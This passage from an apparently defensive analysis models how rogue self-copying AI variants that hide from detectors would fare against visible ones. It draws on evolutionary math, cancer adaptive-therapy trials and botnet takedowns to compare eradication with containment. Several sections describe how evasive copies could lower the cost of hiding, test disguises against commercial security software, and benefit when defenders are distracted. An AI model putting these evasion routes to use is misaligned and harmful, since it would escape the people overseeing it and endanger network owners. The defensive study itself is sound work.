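In each generation of the new model, only one of two actions leads to offspring, and every individual must choose without knowing which. A lineage whose members all chose the same action would die out the first time that action failed, so the best strategy is for members to split between the two actions. If the first action succeeds 40% of the time, the lineage grows fastest in the long run when 40% of its members choose it.

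Lo and Zhao then change the environment so that the first action succeeds 60% of the time. One individual in 10,000 already behaves in the way that suits the new conditions, and the rest still follow the old 40% rule. The population can adapt in three ways:

- *Darwinian*: behaviour never changes within a lineage, so the rare well-adapted lineage has to outgrow the other.
- *Lamarckian*: individuals also learn, closing a tenth of the gap to the best behaviour in each generation, and pass on what they have learned.
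- *Agent-directed*: before learning, individuals also try out one or more changed versions of their behaviour and keep the best. Each version closes a random share of the gap, up to half.

The table shows how many generations the population needs on average to recover the growth it lost when the environment changed.

| Form of adaptation | 90% recovered | 99% recovered | 99.9% recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
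| Darwinian | 125 | 145 | 160 |
| Lamarckian | 11 | 22 | 33 |
| Agent-directed, one version tried | 3.4 | 6.2 | 9.0 |
| Agent-directed, ten versions tried | 2.0 | 3.9 | 5.2 |

Darwinian adaptation is slow mainly because the well-adapted lineage starts out rare. Its growth advantage is about 0.081 per generation, so catching up takes roughly ln(10,000) / 0.081, or 114 generations. Lo and Zhao call this delay the *seed penalty*. The same kind of calculation gave the 44 days in the takedown example. Learning avoids this delay because the common lineage can improve without being replaced by the rare one.

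If a generation of rogue copies took three days, 145 generations would take more than 14 months, 22 would take about nine weeks, and 6.2 would take less than three weeks. The evasive copies in the earlier example took 299 days to become rare again. Copies that reduced the cost of hiding through learning, at the Lamarckian speed, would have removed nearly all of it long before then.

A short calculation shows how much this would protect them. Suppose takedown has stopped, evasive and detectable copies are equally common, and hiding costs a fraction c of growth. In each generation, here the time in which detectable copies double, the evasive copies remove a fraction λ of whatever cost remains. The costs of all later generations then add up to c/λ, and detectable copies end up outnumbering evasive ones by a factor of:

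2^(c/λ)

With c = 0.1 and λ = 0.1, that factor is only 2. Evasive copies fall to a third of the population and stay there because both variants then grow at the same rate. With λ = 0.03, the factor is about 10. Evasive copies fall to one in a thousand, as they did when the cost was fixed, only if they improve by no more than 1% per generation.

The sum assumes that redesign can eventually remove the whole cost and that detectable copies do not get better at growing in the meantime. If part of the cost comes from slow connections or extra chips, that part will remain, and evasive copies will keep declining at a rate that depends on its size.

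Lo and Zhao's assumptions favour learning in other ways. Their Darwinian population has no mutation, so nothing new can arise. Every attempt at learning moves behaviour in the right direction, and an outside evaluator picks the best version. In the long run, learning beats selection only if it closes more than about 8% of the gap per generation, and Lo and Zhao use 10% in their example.

A rogue copy would have no such evaluator for its disguise. Copies that defenders remove cannot report what gave them away, and a surviving copy may not know whether its disguise worked or nobody looked for it. It could test its disguise against security software that anyone can buy, but defenders might use something else.

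In the model, when the evaluator has the wrong target, learning quickly moves behaviour to that target and keeps it there, and trying more versions only speeds up the mistake. Natural selection can still correct the error, because it depends on which individuals leave offspring, but the correction may be very slow. If the evaluator aimed at 55% when the best behaviour was 60%, a lineage adapted to 60% would have a growth advantage of only about 0.005 per generation. Starting from one in 10,000, it would need about 1,800 generations to become as common as the lineage with the wrong target.

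Defenders who keep their detection methods secret may therefore slow redesign more than selection, because the copies a detector misses will multiply whether or not they know how it works. Secrecy makes it harder for copies to redesign themselves to hide better, but it does much less to stop them from reducing the cost of evasion. A copy can measure that cost itself by timing its disguised traffic and counting how many of its hidden installations fail.

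The case for exploiting the cost of evasion is strongest when evasive copies cannot redesign themselves. A small, slow model on a television box might pass on the same clumsy disguise for many generations. More capable models, which defenders have most reason to fear, could improve their disguises.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to have a measurable way of telling when a system of AI agents has become able to evolve. For the cost of evasion, the quantity to measure would be λ. To estimate it, researchers could repeat the Toronto experiment with a worm that conceals itself and can edit its own hiding tools, then compare c in the first and seventh generations. The original worm's longest chain was seven generations. At λ = 0.1, a cost of 10% would fall to about 5% between the first generation and the seventh. With only 33 hosts,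 researchers would need many runs to detect that difference.

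## Whether detectable and evasive copies compete

Detectable copies can suppress evasive ones only if both need the same scarce resource. Slower growth alone does not stop evasive copies from spreading. In the 44-day example, they kept multiplying after takedown stopped, even as their share of all copies fell.

### Two variants on one set of machines

Ecologists often describe this kind of shortage with the Lotka–Volterra competition equations, named after two mathematicians who worked on populations in the 1920s. For D detectable and E evasive copies that use the same machines, the equations are:

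change in D per day = rD(1 − (D + E)/K) − uD − dD

change in E per day = r(1 − c)E(1 − (D + E)/K) − uE − eE

K is the capacity, the number of copies the machines can hold. The bracketed term is the share of capacity still free, which determines how often an attempt to spread finds a usable machine. On an empty network it is close to 1, and both variants multiply at full speed. When copies fill three-quarters of the capacity, both multiply at a quarter of that speed.

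As before, c is the cost of evasion, and d and e are the takedown rates. Turnover removes copies of both variants at rate u. Because turnover has its own term, r here counts only new copies.

The table shows how a rare evasive variant fares as detectable copies fill the machines. In this scenario, detectable copies would double every three days without turnover (r = 0.231), turnover is 5% a day, and nobody is taking copies down.

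| Share of capacity in use | Evasive copies, c = 0 | Evasive copies, c = 0.1 | Evasive copies, c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | double in 3.8 days | double in 4.4 days | double in 6.2 days |
| 50% | double in 11 days | double in 13 days | double in 22 days |
| 75% | double in 89 days | double in 349 days | halve in 72 days |
| 78% | no change | halve in 139 days | halve in 46 days |

Detectable copies level off at 78% of capacity, where the new copies they make just replace the 5% that disappear each day. Evasive copies face the same shortage of machines, so from that point their number holds steady if hiding does not hinder them and falls if it does.

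The rate of decline is easy to work out. Once the detectable population has levelled off, each detectable copy makes u new copies a day. An evasive copy makes only (1 − c) times as many but disappears just as often, so the evasive population changes at a rate of:

(1 − c)u − u = −cu

With c = 0.1 and u = 0.05, the number of evasive copies shrinks by 0.5% a day, so it halves every 139 days and would take almost four years to fall a thousandfold. When machines were plentiful, evasive copies fell by the same factor relative to detectable ones in 299 days. The decline is slower on the crowded network because evasion hinders only the making of new copies, and a crowded population makes few of them. But on the crowded network, the number of evasive copies falls as well as their share.

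Evasive copies decline faster when turnover is higher. At 20% a day, which might be realistic for cheap devices that lose an infection when someone restarts them, evasive copies would halve every 35 days. Without turnover, they would never disappear, however large their disadvantage.

### Competitive release in numbers

Competition may start too late to keep evasive copies very rare. For example, suppose 1,000 detectable copies and one evasive copy begin to spread at the rates above, with c = 0.1, in a network with room for a million copies. After sixty days there are about 770,000 detectable copies, close to the most the network can sustain, and about 290 evasive ones. The number of evasive copies only begins to fall at that point.

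If defenders now remove every detectable copy and miss every evasive one, the 290 evasive copies left face almost no competition. They double every 4.4 days at first and number about 355,000 after seven weeks. If nobody had intervened, there would have been about 230. This is competitive release, and it can be this large even when hiding slows growth only slightly.

The defenders have still cut the total number of rogue copies by more than half, and the 230 evasive copies in the other case would share the network with nearly 800,000 detectable ones. Release on this scale also requires that cleaned machines can be infected again. If the defenders fixed the flaw on each machine as they cleaned it, the surviving copies could spread only into the 230,000 places that had been free all along.

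Steady takedown can also favour evasive copies, and less takedown is needed to do so when the network is full. If defenders remove evasive copies at a tenth of the rate for detectable ones, they can remove about one in 40 detectable copies each day when machines are plentiful before evasive copies gain ground. On the full network, the limit is about one in 160, which would leave the detectable population only 3% smaller than it would be with no takedown.

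### What the tumour models add

In *Turnover modulates the need for a cost of resistance in adaptive therapy*, Strobl, West and colleagues use nearly the same equations for a tumour, except that their drug kills only cells that are trying to divide. They compare continuous treatment at the maximum dose with adaptive therapy, which pauses the drug whenever the tumour has halved and resumes it when the tumour returns to its original size.

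Adaptive therapy, which spares drug-sensitive cells, delayed regrowth even when resistance had no cost. When one cell in a thousand was resistant at the start, the delay was 19 to 211 days, depending mainly on how full the tumour was, with longer delays in fuller tumours. At one in a hundred it was 3 to 104 days. At one in ten there was no benefit, because the drug could not shrink the tumour enough for treatment to be paused.

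They also found the turnover effect derived above. In their model, a cost of resistance made resistant cells rarer in untreated tumours, but eliminated them only if cells were also dying for other reasons. To test this against real tumours, they fitted the model to records from 67 men who had received prostate cancer treatment in cycles, and got a usable fit for 52. Among men with similar estimated turnover, those who relapsed tended to have a lower estimated cost of resistance.

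This is suggestive, but nobody had measured cost or turnover in those men. The model estimated both from a blood marker, and a high value of one could partly compensate for a low value of the other. Thomas and colleagues later tried to separate their effects by giving cells the same doubling time at low and high turnover. They found that cost mattered more and that turnover made little difference to most treatments.

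Models also differ on whether adaptive therapy works only when resistant cells are less fit than sensitive ones. The review *Darwinian Approaches for Cancer Treatment* describes a model of colorectal cancer in which adaptive therapy had a negligible benefit without a substantial difference in fitness. The most general result comes from Viossat and Noble (2021), who prove in *A theoretical analysis of tumour containment* that if extra sensitive cells always slow the growth of fully resistant ones, holding a tumour at a given size for as long as any sensitive cells remain keeps it from exceeding that size for longest. This holds even if resistant cells are as fit as sensitive ones, or fitter. If the two kinds of cell do not compete, aggressive treatment is likely to do better.

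In their main example, a tumour whose sensitive cells all die at once regrows to its original size in 186 days, and ideal containment extends this to 340 days. That is a large gain for a tumour at only 0.5% of its capacity, and it depends on their choice of Gompertzian growth, which fits many tumours well. Under this growth law, cells multiply a little more slowly each time the tumour doubles in size, so cells in this tumour multiply 30% more slowly than cells in one a tenth of its size. In the Lotka–Volterra equations, the difference would be less than half a per cent.

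Worms probably spread more as the Lotka–Volterra equations describe. The success rate of a worm that tries addresses at random falls in proportion to the share of machines already infected, so the worm hardly slows until a good part of them are infected. If rogue copies spread this way, containment would help much less than it does in Viossat and Noble's tumour model, unless the network was already fairly full.

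Viossat and Noble also show that the kind of cost matters. If resistance halves a cell's growth rate whatever its surroundings, progression takes twice as long under both ideal containment and aggressive treatment, so the cost makes neither strategy relatively better once treatment has begun. It would have a larger effect in a model with cell turnover. Containment gains a further advantage when sensitive cells harm resistant ones more than resistant cells harm each other. For rogue copies, c is a cost that applies whatever the surroundings. A disguise that failed mainly when machines were scarce would be a better reason to spare detectable copies.

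A cell's position in a tumour also limits where it can spread, which is mostly not true of software. *The impact of the spatial heterogeneity of resistant cells and fibroblasts* (Masud, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reports simulations of continuous treatment in which each tumour cell could divide only into an empty neighbouring space. When resistant cells started in one clump, the tumour took 1,662 days to progress, compared with 372 days when they were scattered at random. The grid model that Strobl and colleagues published in 2022 also showed that resistant cells limit each other's growth, as sensitive cells do. Rogue copies on the open internet are more like the scattered cells, because they can reach a machine in another country as easily as one next door. Copies stuck inside one company's closed network might behave more like the clump.

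### What copies would compete for

In the model so far, both variants use exactly the same machines. A more general version replaces D + E in the second equation with βD + E, where β is how much of the evasive variant's room one detectable copy takes up, compared with one evasive copy. If β is 1, the variants share all their machines, and if it is 0, they share none.

A small private refuge is enough for evasive copies to escape suppression by detectable ones. With c = 0.1 and the same turnover, detectable copies that have filled their machines stop a rare evasive variant from growing only if β is above about 0.97. With c = 0.3, β must be above 0.88. If β is 0.5, evasive copies double every nine days on a network where detectable copies stopped growing long ago.

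Of the resources that copies might compete for, vulnerable devices are the most like space in a tumour. A model's weights fill most of a graphics card's memory, so a second model of the same size may not fit. But the supply of vulnerable devices is large and still growing. Air and colleagues note that the smaller models that copied themselves in their tests can fit on high-end consumer graphics cards, so gaming computers could host copies as well as servers.

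Some devices are open to only one group. Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026) describes boxes that, according to Google, the Chinese manufacturer Videostrong infected before selling them. (A *botnet* is a group of infected devices controlled remotely.) Rivals therefore had no chance to infect the boxes first. Videostrong then sold access to several criminal groups and loaded their software onto the same boxes, so the groups shared devices instead of fighting over them. They could share because relaying internet traffic uses very little of a device's capacity, whereas running a large model would use much more.

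Detectable and evasive copies would compete less over rented processors. Both would bid against every legitimate customer, so detectable copies would have to rent a noticeable share of the whole market before they raised prices or caused a shortage for evasive copies. A small cloud company that does few checks on its customers might be different, since it could run out of processors.

Copies partly compete for stolen accounts. Two copies can use the same password, but they share the account's spending limit, and if a noisy copy gets the account closed, the quiet one loses it too. Money from victims can also run out, since once one copy has stolen a person's savings, nothing is left for the next. But neither supply is likely to run short globally any time soon. A worm that runs on captured machines may need hardly any money, because, as Guan and colleagues point out, stolen computing power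 makes each new infection free for the attacker.

### Botnets that evict their rivals

Some existing malware competes for machines. The Mirai botnet appeared in 2016 and took over routers, cameras and other household devices. Its infections peaked at 600,000, according to *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*. Its creators published the source code, and dozens of variants followed. In *Examining mirai's battle over the internet of things*, Griffioen and Doerr studied how these variants competed for devices.

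Trend Micro's *Worm War* describes malware that, once it controls a device, kills any rival program already running there and blocks other malware that might take over. Mirai can do this, and so can Kaiten and Qbot, two other families whose code criminals can download. They compete mainly for routers, and Trend Micro considers the botnet with the most routers to be the most powerful.

Eviction could suppress evasive copies far more than their slower growth does. If detectable copies on the full network also found and killed 2% of evasive copies each day, the evasive population would halve every 28 days instead of every 139. Even if hiding didn't slow growth, it would halve every 35 days.

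But evasive copies can evict too, and they have an extra reason to, because a noisy program on the same machine may attract an investigator who finds both. In March 2026, researchers at Nokia Deepfield reported a new descendant of Mirai on tens of thousands of Android TV boxes. According to FastNetMon's *Aisuru and KimWolf disrupted, but the botnet cycle continues*, it appeared to work from a list of vulnerable devices instead of the automated scanning typical of earlier variants, and it aggressively removed competing malware. Scanning is one of the easiest things for a defender to notice, so this malware combined a comparatively quiet way of spreading with eviction.

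*The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* (2023) concluded that two other botnets, Hajime and Mozi, did not compete for hosts. Over eight months, fewer than 0.5% of their internet addresses overlapped on an average day, and there were only 611 possible cases of one botnet taking a device from the other.

That conclusion may be a little strong. Hajime and Mozi both close the openings they came in through, so they would rarely take devices from each other even if they were competing for the same uninfected ones. Better evidence against competition is that they shared few break-in methods, which suggests that they mostly infected different devices. Detectable and evasive AI variants of separate origin might also infect mostly different devices, but two variants of one model with the same attack skills would probably compete for the same devices more often, as Mirai's descendants do.

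### What happened to Rapper Bot's devices

In August 2025, the US Department of Justice charged the alleged owner of Rapper Bot, a botnet that customers hired to knock websites offline with floods of traffic. Rapper Bot had competed directly with another botnet, Aisuru, for vulnerable devices. Roland Dobbins, an engineer at the network security company Netscout, told Krebs on Security (2025) that Aisuru's operators quickly seized devices freed by the takedown, and that the remaining botnets had "pieced out" Rapper Bot's devices. He said that even after someone restarts and cleans a device, it generally gets infected again within minutes.

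This is competitive release between botnets. The police had seized the command servers, but the devices were still vulnerable, so another botnet could take them over. It is less clear how much this helped Aisuru, because Dobbins did not say how many devices changed hands and Aisuru was already growing. Its operators had reportedly broken into a router maker's update server in April, and in May, three months before the takedown, one of its attacks passed 11 terabits a second. By October it had about 300,000 devices and its attacks had reached almost 30 terabits a second.

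The episode is not evidence that evasion slows growth. Aisuru survived because investigators had gone after Rapper Bot, not because it was quiet. It was launching the largest attacks anyone had recorded. It also had no growth disadvantage for Rapper Bot to exploit. Release required only that the two botnets compete for the same devices.

A broader takedown had a different result. On 19 March 2026, American, German and Canadian authorities seized the servers behind Aisuru and three related botnets at the same time. Bitsight's *Who Invited Aisuru to the LAN Party?* reports that Aisuru had been issuing about 1,559 attack commands a day. It went silent for three weeks, then resumed at about 521 a day and did not return to its earlier rate in the following months. Seizing the servers of several competitors at once may have left fewer large botnets ready to take over the infected devices. But Bitsight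 counted commands, not infected devices, so another group could have taken many of the devices without appearing in its figures.

Aisuru also didn't become much stealthier at first. Its operators stopped changing servers constantly and used roughly one at a time for weeks. But they later began installing software that looked up its servers through the Ethereum blockchain, which is harder for the authorities to shut down than an ordinary web address.

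### Copies that help one another

Two AI variants might not be rivals even where machines are scarce. Copies of the same model may have the same goals and could tell each other which machines they hold, as the Toronto worm's copies did. An evasive variant derived from a detectable one might inherit both the goals and this behavior. Botnets usually cooperate only with other botnets that have the same owner.

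Bitsight found that two botnets, Aisuru and Kimwolf, shared infrastructure, and thinks the same people may run both. Aisuru was able to pass customers' traffic through infected devices, which is much less conspicuous than flooding websites, but it was apparently used mainly for attacks while Kimwolf carried the traffic. If this is right, one owner had both a conspicuous botnet and a less conspicuous one, and had little reason to let either displace the other.

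Detectable copies could also supply computing power that evasive ones lack. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that machines with graphics processors, once captured by the Toronto worm, could answer queries for copies further down the chain. A detectable copy on a powerful server might likewise run queries for an evasive copy on a television box. In the model, β would then be negative, meaning that extra detectable copies make evasive ones grow faster. Removing detectable copies would therefore slow the evasive ones, and sparing the detectable copies would be a defender's worst option.

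Help of this kind may not last between variants with different goals. A copy that accepts computing power from others and gives none back has more left for spreading, so selection would tend to favour it. Copies that can recognise their own variant and help only that variant might avoid this, but they would then compete with the variants they refused to help.

A more capable model could displace both detectable and evasive copies of an older one. In the scenario *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, about 100,000 rogue AIs are running when a stronger model leaks, and it soon replaces most of them while the total rises to about a million. Machines are not yet scarce at that point, and the older AIs decline because people and AIs switch to the better model. Whether a copy of the old model was detectable or evasive would then matter fairly little.

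### Noise, defences and attention

Detectable copies can harm evasive ones without using any of their resources, by making people angry enough to act. A reader commenting on the Krebs article about Aisuru said that attackers repeatedly took over a home router in 2024. The reader noticed because every device in the house lost usable internet access for about twenty seconds every two or three minutes, and eventually stopped the intrusions by turning off optional features on the router. A quieter intruder might have stayed for years, but once those features were off, it could not have got in the same way.

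The same thing can happen on a larger scale. Dobbins told Krebs on Security that floods of traffic from infected home devices were degrading service for internet companies' other customers, and that many of these companies were only now learning to suppress outgoing attacks. In the rogue AI scenario, governments respond to the spread of rogue copies by requiring cloud companies to check their customers' identities thoroughly. These checks would also hinder evasive copies, though the more capable ones find ways around them.

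Ecologists call this *apparent competition*. Two species that share an enemy can seem to compete because more of one brings more of the enemy. This effect could hold evasive copies back even where β is zero, but only if people react to the detectable ones. A defender who deliberately left detectable copies alone would give up much of it.

Becoming conspicuous is also risky for copies, and some malware operators have responded to that risk by changing their business. In October 2025, Krebs on Security reported that the operators of the Aisuru botnet had overhauled it to rent out infected devices, a "more low-key, lucrative and sustainable" business. If quieter work also pays better, as that description suggests, detectable copies have no growth advantage even before counting the risk of being conspicuous.

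Detectable copies can also protect evasive ones by keeping defenders busy. In the scenario, governments and companies go after the most harmful AIs first, and many of the ones they shut down had failed to hide what they were doing. This priority is sensible, but it leaves defenders less time to look for evasive copies.

As a rough illustration of the size of this effect, suppose a security team can investigate fifty alerts a day and cannot tell in advance which are worth its time. If detectable copies cause 450 alerts a day and evasive copies cause fifty, then on average only five of the team's fifty daily investigations are of alerts from evasive copies. Without the detectable copies, the team could investigate all fifty of the evasive copies' alerts, ten times as many.

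This could outweigh competitive release. Suppose the distracted team removes 2% of evasive copies a day on the crowded network in the earlier example. Together with the shortage of machines, this shrinks the evasive population by about 2.5% a day. Once the detectable copies are gone, the evasive copies have enough room to grow by 15.8% a day, but the team now removes 20% a day, so they shrink by about 4% a day. They do worse without their competitors because the defenders' added attention hurts them more than the freed machines help.

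## What the answer means for takedown

Defenders who discover rogue copies could try to remove all of them before an evasive variant appears (*early eradication*). They could keep removing every copy they can find for as long as any remain (*sustained maximal takedown*). Or they could keep the number of copies below a limit but leave some detectable ones to compete with evasive ones (*containment*).

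This choice depends less on the cost of evasion than on how many copies are running, whether any are already evasive, and whether defenders can protect machines without finding the copies.

### Before the first evasive copy

If a population starts with only detectable copies, an evasive one has to arise from them. Suppose each copying event has the same small chance, u, of producing an evasive copy, perhaps because an error changes how the new copy behaves. (In the competition equations u was the rate of turnover, but here it is a probability.) The chance that B copying events produce no evasive copy is (1 − u) multiplied by itself B times, which is almost exactly exp(−uB). The chance that at least one has arisen is therefore:

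1 − exp(−uB)

The table uses an invented value for u of 1 in 100,000, and copies that double every three days from a single machine.

| Copying events (B) | Days since the first copy | Chance that an evasive copy has arisen |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 40 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 50 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 60 | over 99.9% |

A complete sweep would almost certainly come in time on day 30 and too late on day 60. Early eradication also makes any disadvantage of evasion irrelevant, because there would be no evasive variant to hold back.

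But the sweep has to be complete. If defenders have a 99% chance of finding each of 1,000 copies, about ten will survive, and those ten can grow back to 1,000 in only 20 days. A second sweep right after the first would probably catch them, unless they survived because they were hard to find.

Deliberate redesign breaks the assumption that evasion arises rarely and at random. A capable copy might rewrite itself to avoid detection on its first day, or a person might release an evasive variant at the outset. Many copies could also change at once, for example when somebody publishes a better tool for hiding traffic. *Beyond Darwin* (Lagache, Salzet and colleagues, 2026) describes a similarly uneven pattern in a study of one type of breast cancer, where most large changes in the number of gene copies arose in one or two short bursts, followed by long periods of stability.

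If evasion arises this way, a small number of copying events is little reassurance. Acting early would still help, because fewer copies would be working on a disguise and defenders would have fewer machines to search. But a failed sweep could prompt the surviving copies to redesign themselves.

### What came back after earlier takedowns

Sustained maximal takedown has the advantage that defenders don't need to know how many copies are evasive. Taking down each detectable copy stops the harm it is doing and prevents it from making more copies. Defenders can then spend more of their time looking for the evasive ones.

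The disadvantage of maximal takedown is competitive release, meaning that removing detectable copies frees evasive ones from competition. *Does High-Dose Antimicrobial Chemotherapy Prevent the Evolution of Resistance?* separates the same two effects in drug treatment. A higher dose leaves fewer sensitive microbes that could mutate, but it also frees any resistant microbes already present from their competitors. Maximal takedown of rogue copies therefore looks best when evasive copies are absent or don't compete much with detectable ones.

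Police have repeatedly taken down websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic. In December 2022 the FBI seized the web addresses of 48 such services, and in May 2023 the authorities seized the addresses of 11, nine of which had returned after the first wave. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that 23 services never returned after the first wave, while 25 came back under new addresses, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 came back after the second wave.

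Selection would produce this, since the services that gave up in December were gone by May. The services had also changed. American companies had registered 88% of the addresses seized in the first wave but 69% of those in the second. The median time between an operator buying a new address and getting the site working fell from eight hours to two. There are too few cases to rule out chance.

Sites that returned after the takedowns had 80–90% fewer visitors. The first wave of takedowns cut attacks worldwide by 20–40% for six weeks at most, and the second wave had little measurable effect.

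Malware has come back in a similar way. In May 2025, an international police operation disrupted DanaBot, a program that began as a tool for stealing banking details. Paganini reported its return that November in *New Danabot Windows version appears in the threat landscape after May disruption* (2025). DanaBot's operators had rebuilt its command servers on Tor, a network that hides a server's location, according to ThaiCERT's *DanaBot Resurfaces After Six-Month Hiatus Despite Major Takedown Operation* (2025).

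Kimwolf, the botnet of Android television boxes, changed faster. Takedowns of its web domains disrupted it twice in December 2025. By 3 February 2026, the security group Unit 42 had found a new version that could look up its command servers through any of five public Ethereum services. If those failed, it used a hidden address on Tor. According to Unit 42's *Kimwolf v7*, the developers added the Tor backup in direct response to the December takedowns. Police seized servers in March and arrested an alleged operator in May, but CyberScoop reported in *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say* that the botnet was still running in August. It is unclear whether the same people made the new version.

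The authorities attacked both botnets' command servers, and the operators changed how those servers worked. Neither change gives detectable copies an obvious advantage. Looking up an address on a blockchain takes almost no computing power, so it probably slows a botnet's growth very little.

All of these recoveries depended on people, whom police can arrest. *Marked for Disruption* (2021) warns that operators who escape prosecution may revive a botnet and make it harder to take down next time. It also reports that takedowns involving seizures seem to work best in the long run. Vu and colleagues found signs that repeated action made customers feel less safe and drove some operators out of the market.

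Takedown may have less of a lasting effect on a rogue AI with no human operator, because there is nobody to arrest. But there would also be no operator to rebuild it, so if defenders removed every copy, the AI would return only if somebody released it again. With an open-weight model, that might require little more than a download.

### What containment achieved in patients

The best evidence for containment comes from a small trial in men with advanced prostate cancer. Researchers at the Moffitt Cancer Center started it in 2015, and *Bringing evolutionary cancer therapy to the clinic* calls it the first clinical trial of an evolutionary therapy. The men took abiraterone, a drug that blocks the production of testosterone, which most prostate cancers need to grow. Doctors tracked each man's cancer by measuring PSA, a protein in the blood that rises and falls with the amount of cancer. They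 stopped the drug when PSA had fallen by half and resumed it when PSA returned to its original level.

*Evolution-based mathematical models significantly prolong response to abiraterone* (Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues, 2022) compared 17 men on this schedule with 16 who took the drug continuously.

| | Adaptive treatment | Continuous treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 17 | 16 |
| Median time until the cancer progressed | 33.5 months | 14.3 months |
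| Median survival | 58.5 months | 31.3 months |
| Average share of time without the drug | 46% | 0% |

The differences are large, but the researchers did not assign the men to treatments at random. They found the comparison group by searching the hospital's records for men who met the trial's conditions and had chosen continuous treatment, so the two groups could have differed in ways that affected how long they lived. The men on adaptive treatment also had more frequent blood tests.

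Zhang and colleagues estimate that sensitive cells grew by 1.56% a day and resistant ones by 0.91%, which is about 42% slower. If evasive copies were slowed that much, those in the 44-day takedown example would retreat faster than they had advanced. The estimate is indirect, however, because the researchers inferred both rates from PSA.

An earlier randomised trial found no clear advantage in pausing hormone treatment. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the trial's first eight months of continuous treatment, which in their simulations left too few sensitive cells to compete.

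In a mouse experiment, adaptive treatment with a lung cancer drug did worse than continuous treatment (Pressley, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026, *Density dependence and evolvability limit adaptive therapy in non-small cell lung cancer*). The treatment groups had five mice each. Untreated mice survived for 52 days on average, mice on adaptive treatment for 127 and mice on continuous treatment for 221.

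The untreated tumours grew exponentially, with almost no sign that cells were running short of space or food. The models also suggested that resistance built up faster during treatment than it faded during pauses. In simulations, pausing the drug usually helped only if resistance faded several times faster than it had built up. A rogue AI spreading among millions of uninfected devices might resemble these tumours, with plenty of room to grow and evasion that fades far more slowly than it spreads.

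Seyedi, Teo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing Adaptive Therapy Protocols Using Gemcitabine and Capecitabine in a Preclinical Model*, randomly assigned mice with breast cancer to different schedules, with six per treatment group. Adjusting the dose of capecitabine alone seemed to lengthen survival, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.065). Alternating two drugs did significantly better than giving high doses of both.

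Defenders could similarly alternate between two detection methods, but using both at once might work better. Suppose each method removes the copies it can detect at a rate of 0.2 a day, and an evasive variant with c = 0.1 can hide from only one of them. The variant's population grows by about 10% a day if defenders alternate the methods, but shrinks by about 1% a day if they use both together. A patient can tolerate only so much of two drugs, whereas running a second detector may do little harm beyond the extra false alarms.

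### When sparing detectable copies helps

Sensitive cells that survive treatment compete with resistant cells, but some of their offspring may become resistant. Hansen, Woods and Read (2017), in *How to Use a Chemotherapeutic Agent*, worked out when the competition outweighs the supply of new resistant cells.

Their result carries over to the model of rogue copies. Suppose defenders hold the total number of copies at N on a network with room for K. Each detectable copy takes up room that evasive copies could have used, so the more evasive copies there are, the more growth it prevents. The number of new evasive copies it produces doesn't depend on how many already exist. Sparing detectable copies therefore slows the evasive population only when the number of evasive copies is greater than:

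u(K − N) / (1 − c)

If there is room for a million copies, 100,000 are tolerated, u = 1 in 100,000 and c = 0.1, this threshold is ten evasive copies. If redesign made one in every thousand new copies evasive, the threshold would be 1,000.

As in the tumour models, containment can work even if evasion has no cost. Slower growth in evasive copies, the cost that c measures, raises the threshold because it leaves less growth for competition to prevent. If c were 0.5, the threshold would rise from 10 copies to 18. Hansen and colleagues show that greater sensitivity to crowding would instead lower the threshold.

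The formula shows whether sparing detectable copies helps, but not how much, so a threshold of ten copies does not by itself make containment an easy choice. The table shows how long 100 evasive copies take to reach the tolerated number on their own, after which defenders can no longer spare detectable copies. It uses the same million-place network, with c = 0.1 and turnover of 5% a day. In this calculation, defenders never find an evasive copy, and detectable copies never produce evasive ones.

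| Copies that defenders tolerate | Days if they remove all detectable copies at once | Days under containment |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29 | 30 |
| 100,000 | 45 | 50 |
| 500,000 | 61 | 158 |

Tolerating 10,000 copies gains the defenders less than a day. To gain months, they would have to let the copies keep using half of the network's capacity. Hansen and colleagues found a similar pattern for infections. Containment could work for more than 2.5 times as long as aggressive treatment before failing, but only if the patient could live with an infection at 80% of the density at which it would stop growing on its own.

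Even the gain of 97 days has a drawback, because the rogue copies would run slightly more in total. Over the full 158 days, the contained population would run for about 79 million *copy-days* (one copy running for one day). If defenders removed all the detectable copies at the start, the total would be about 77 million, nearly all of it after the evasive copies had taken over.

Containment can't reduce total copy-days in this model. Only the presence of other copies slows the evasive ones, so having fewer evasive copies at the end always requires more copy-days along the way. The advantage of containment is that, for most of those months, most of the running copies are ones defenders can find and remove. Defenders could use that time to develop better detectors.

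### Why rogue copies are harder to contain than tumours

Hansen and colleagues call the number of pathogens a patient can live with the *acceptable burden*, and note that some infections, such as bacterial meningitis, have none. There might be no acceptable burden for a rogue AI either. People might tolerate a few thousand copies that only mine cryptocurrency, but they would not tolerate even one that attacks hospitals. A copy spared because it only mines cryptocurrency might also start attacking hospitals later.

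Spared copies also keep reproducing. If copies would otherwise double every three days, a steady population of 10,000 on a mostly empty network produces about 2,300 new copies a day to replace those lost. If u is 1 in 100,000, the chance that at least one evasive copy has arisen passes 50% after 30 days. Unlike sensitive tumour cells, which may mutate but can't learn, spared copies could meanwhile collect passwords and money, and learn from failed attacks.

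Doctors can adjust adaptive therapy because both sensitive and resistant cells produce PSA. Even so, Zhang and colleagues think most patients in their trial received the drug for too long, partly because doctors waited for scans to confirm that a tumour had shrunk. Nobody has an equivalent test for rogue copies. Defenders mostly count the copies they can detect, so a falling count could mean the population is shrinking or evasive copies are replacing detectable ones.

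That problem is likely to get worse. Bollinger and colleagues note that outsiders can see less of an AI system as it moves from the cloud to machines that run it locally. Defenders would then know least about the copies whose number determines whether containment helps.

Nobody would control the dose, either. Each patient in the abiraterone trial had one medical team, but rogue copies would run on machines owned by thousands of companies and households. A cloud company can't reasonably ask its customers to leave an infection in place to help protect strangers, and anyone who cleaned their own machines would weaken the plan.

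The likely failure of eradication isn't enough reason to choose containment. In a 2025 report for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to work reliably against a rogue AI that has spread around the world. But Hansen and colleagues warn that containment can make a bad outlook worse.

### Refuges need interbreeding

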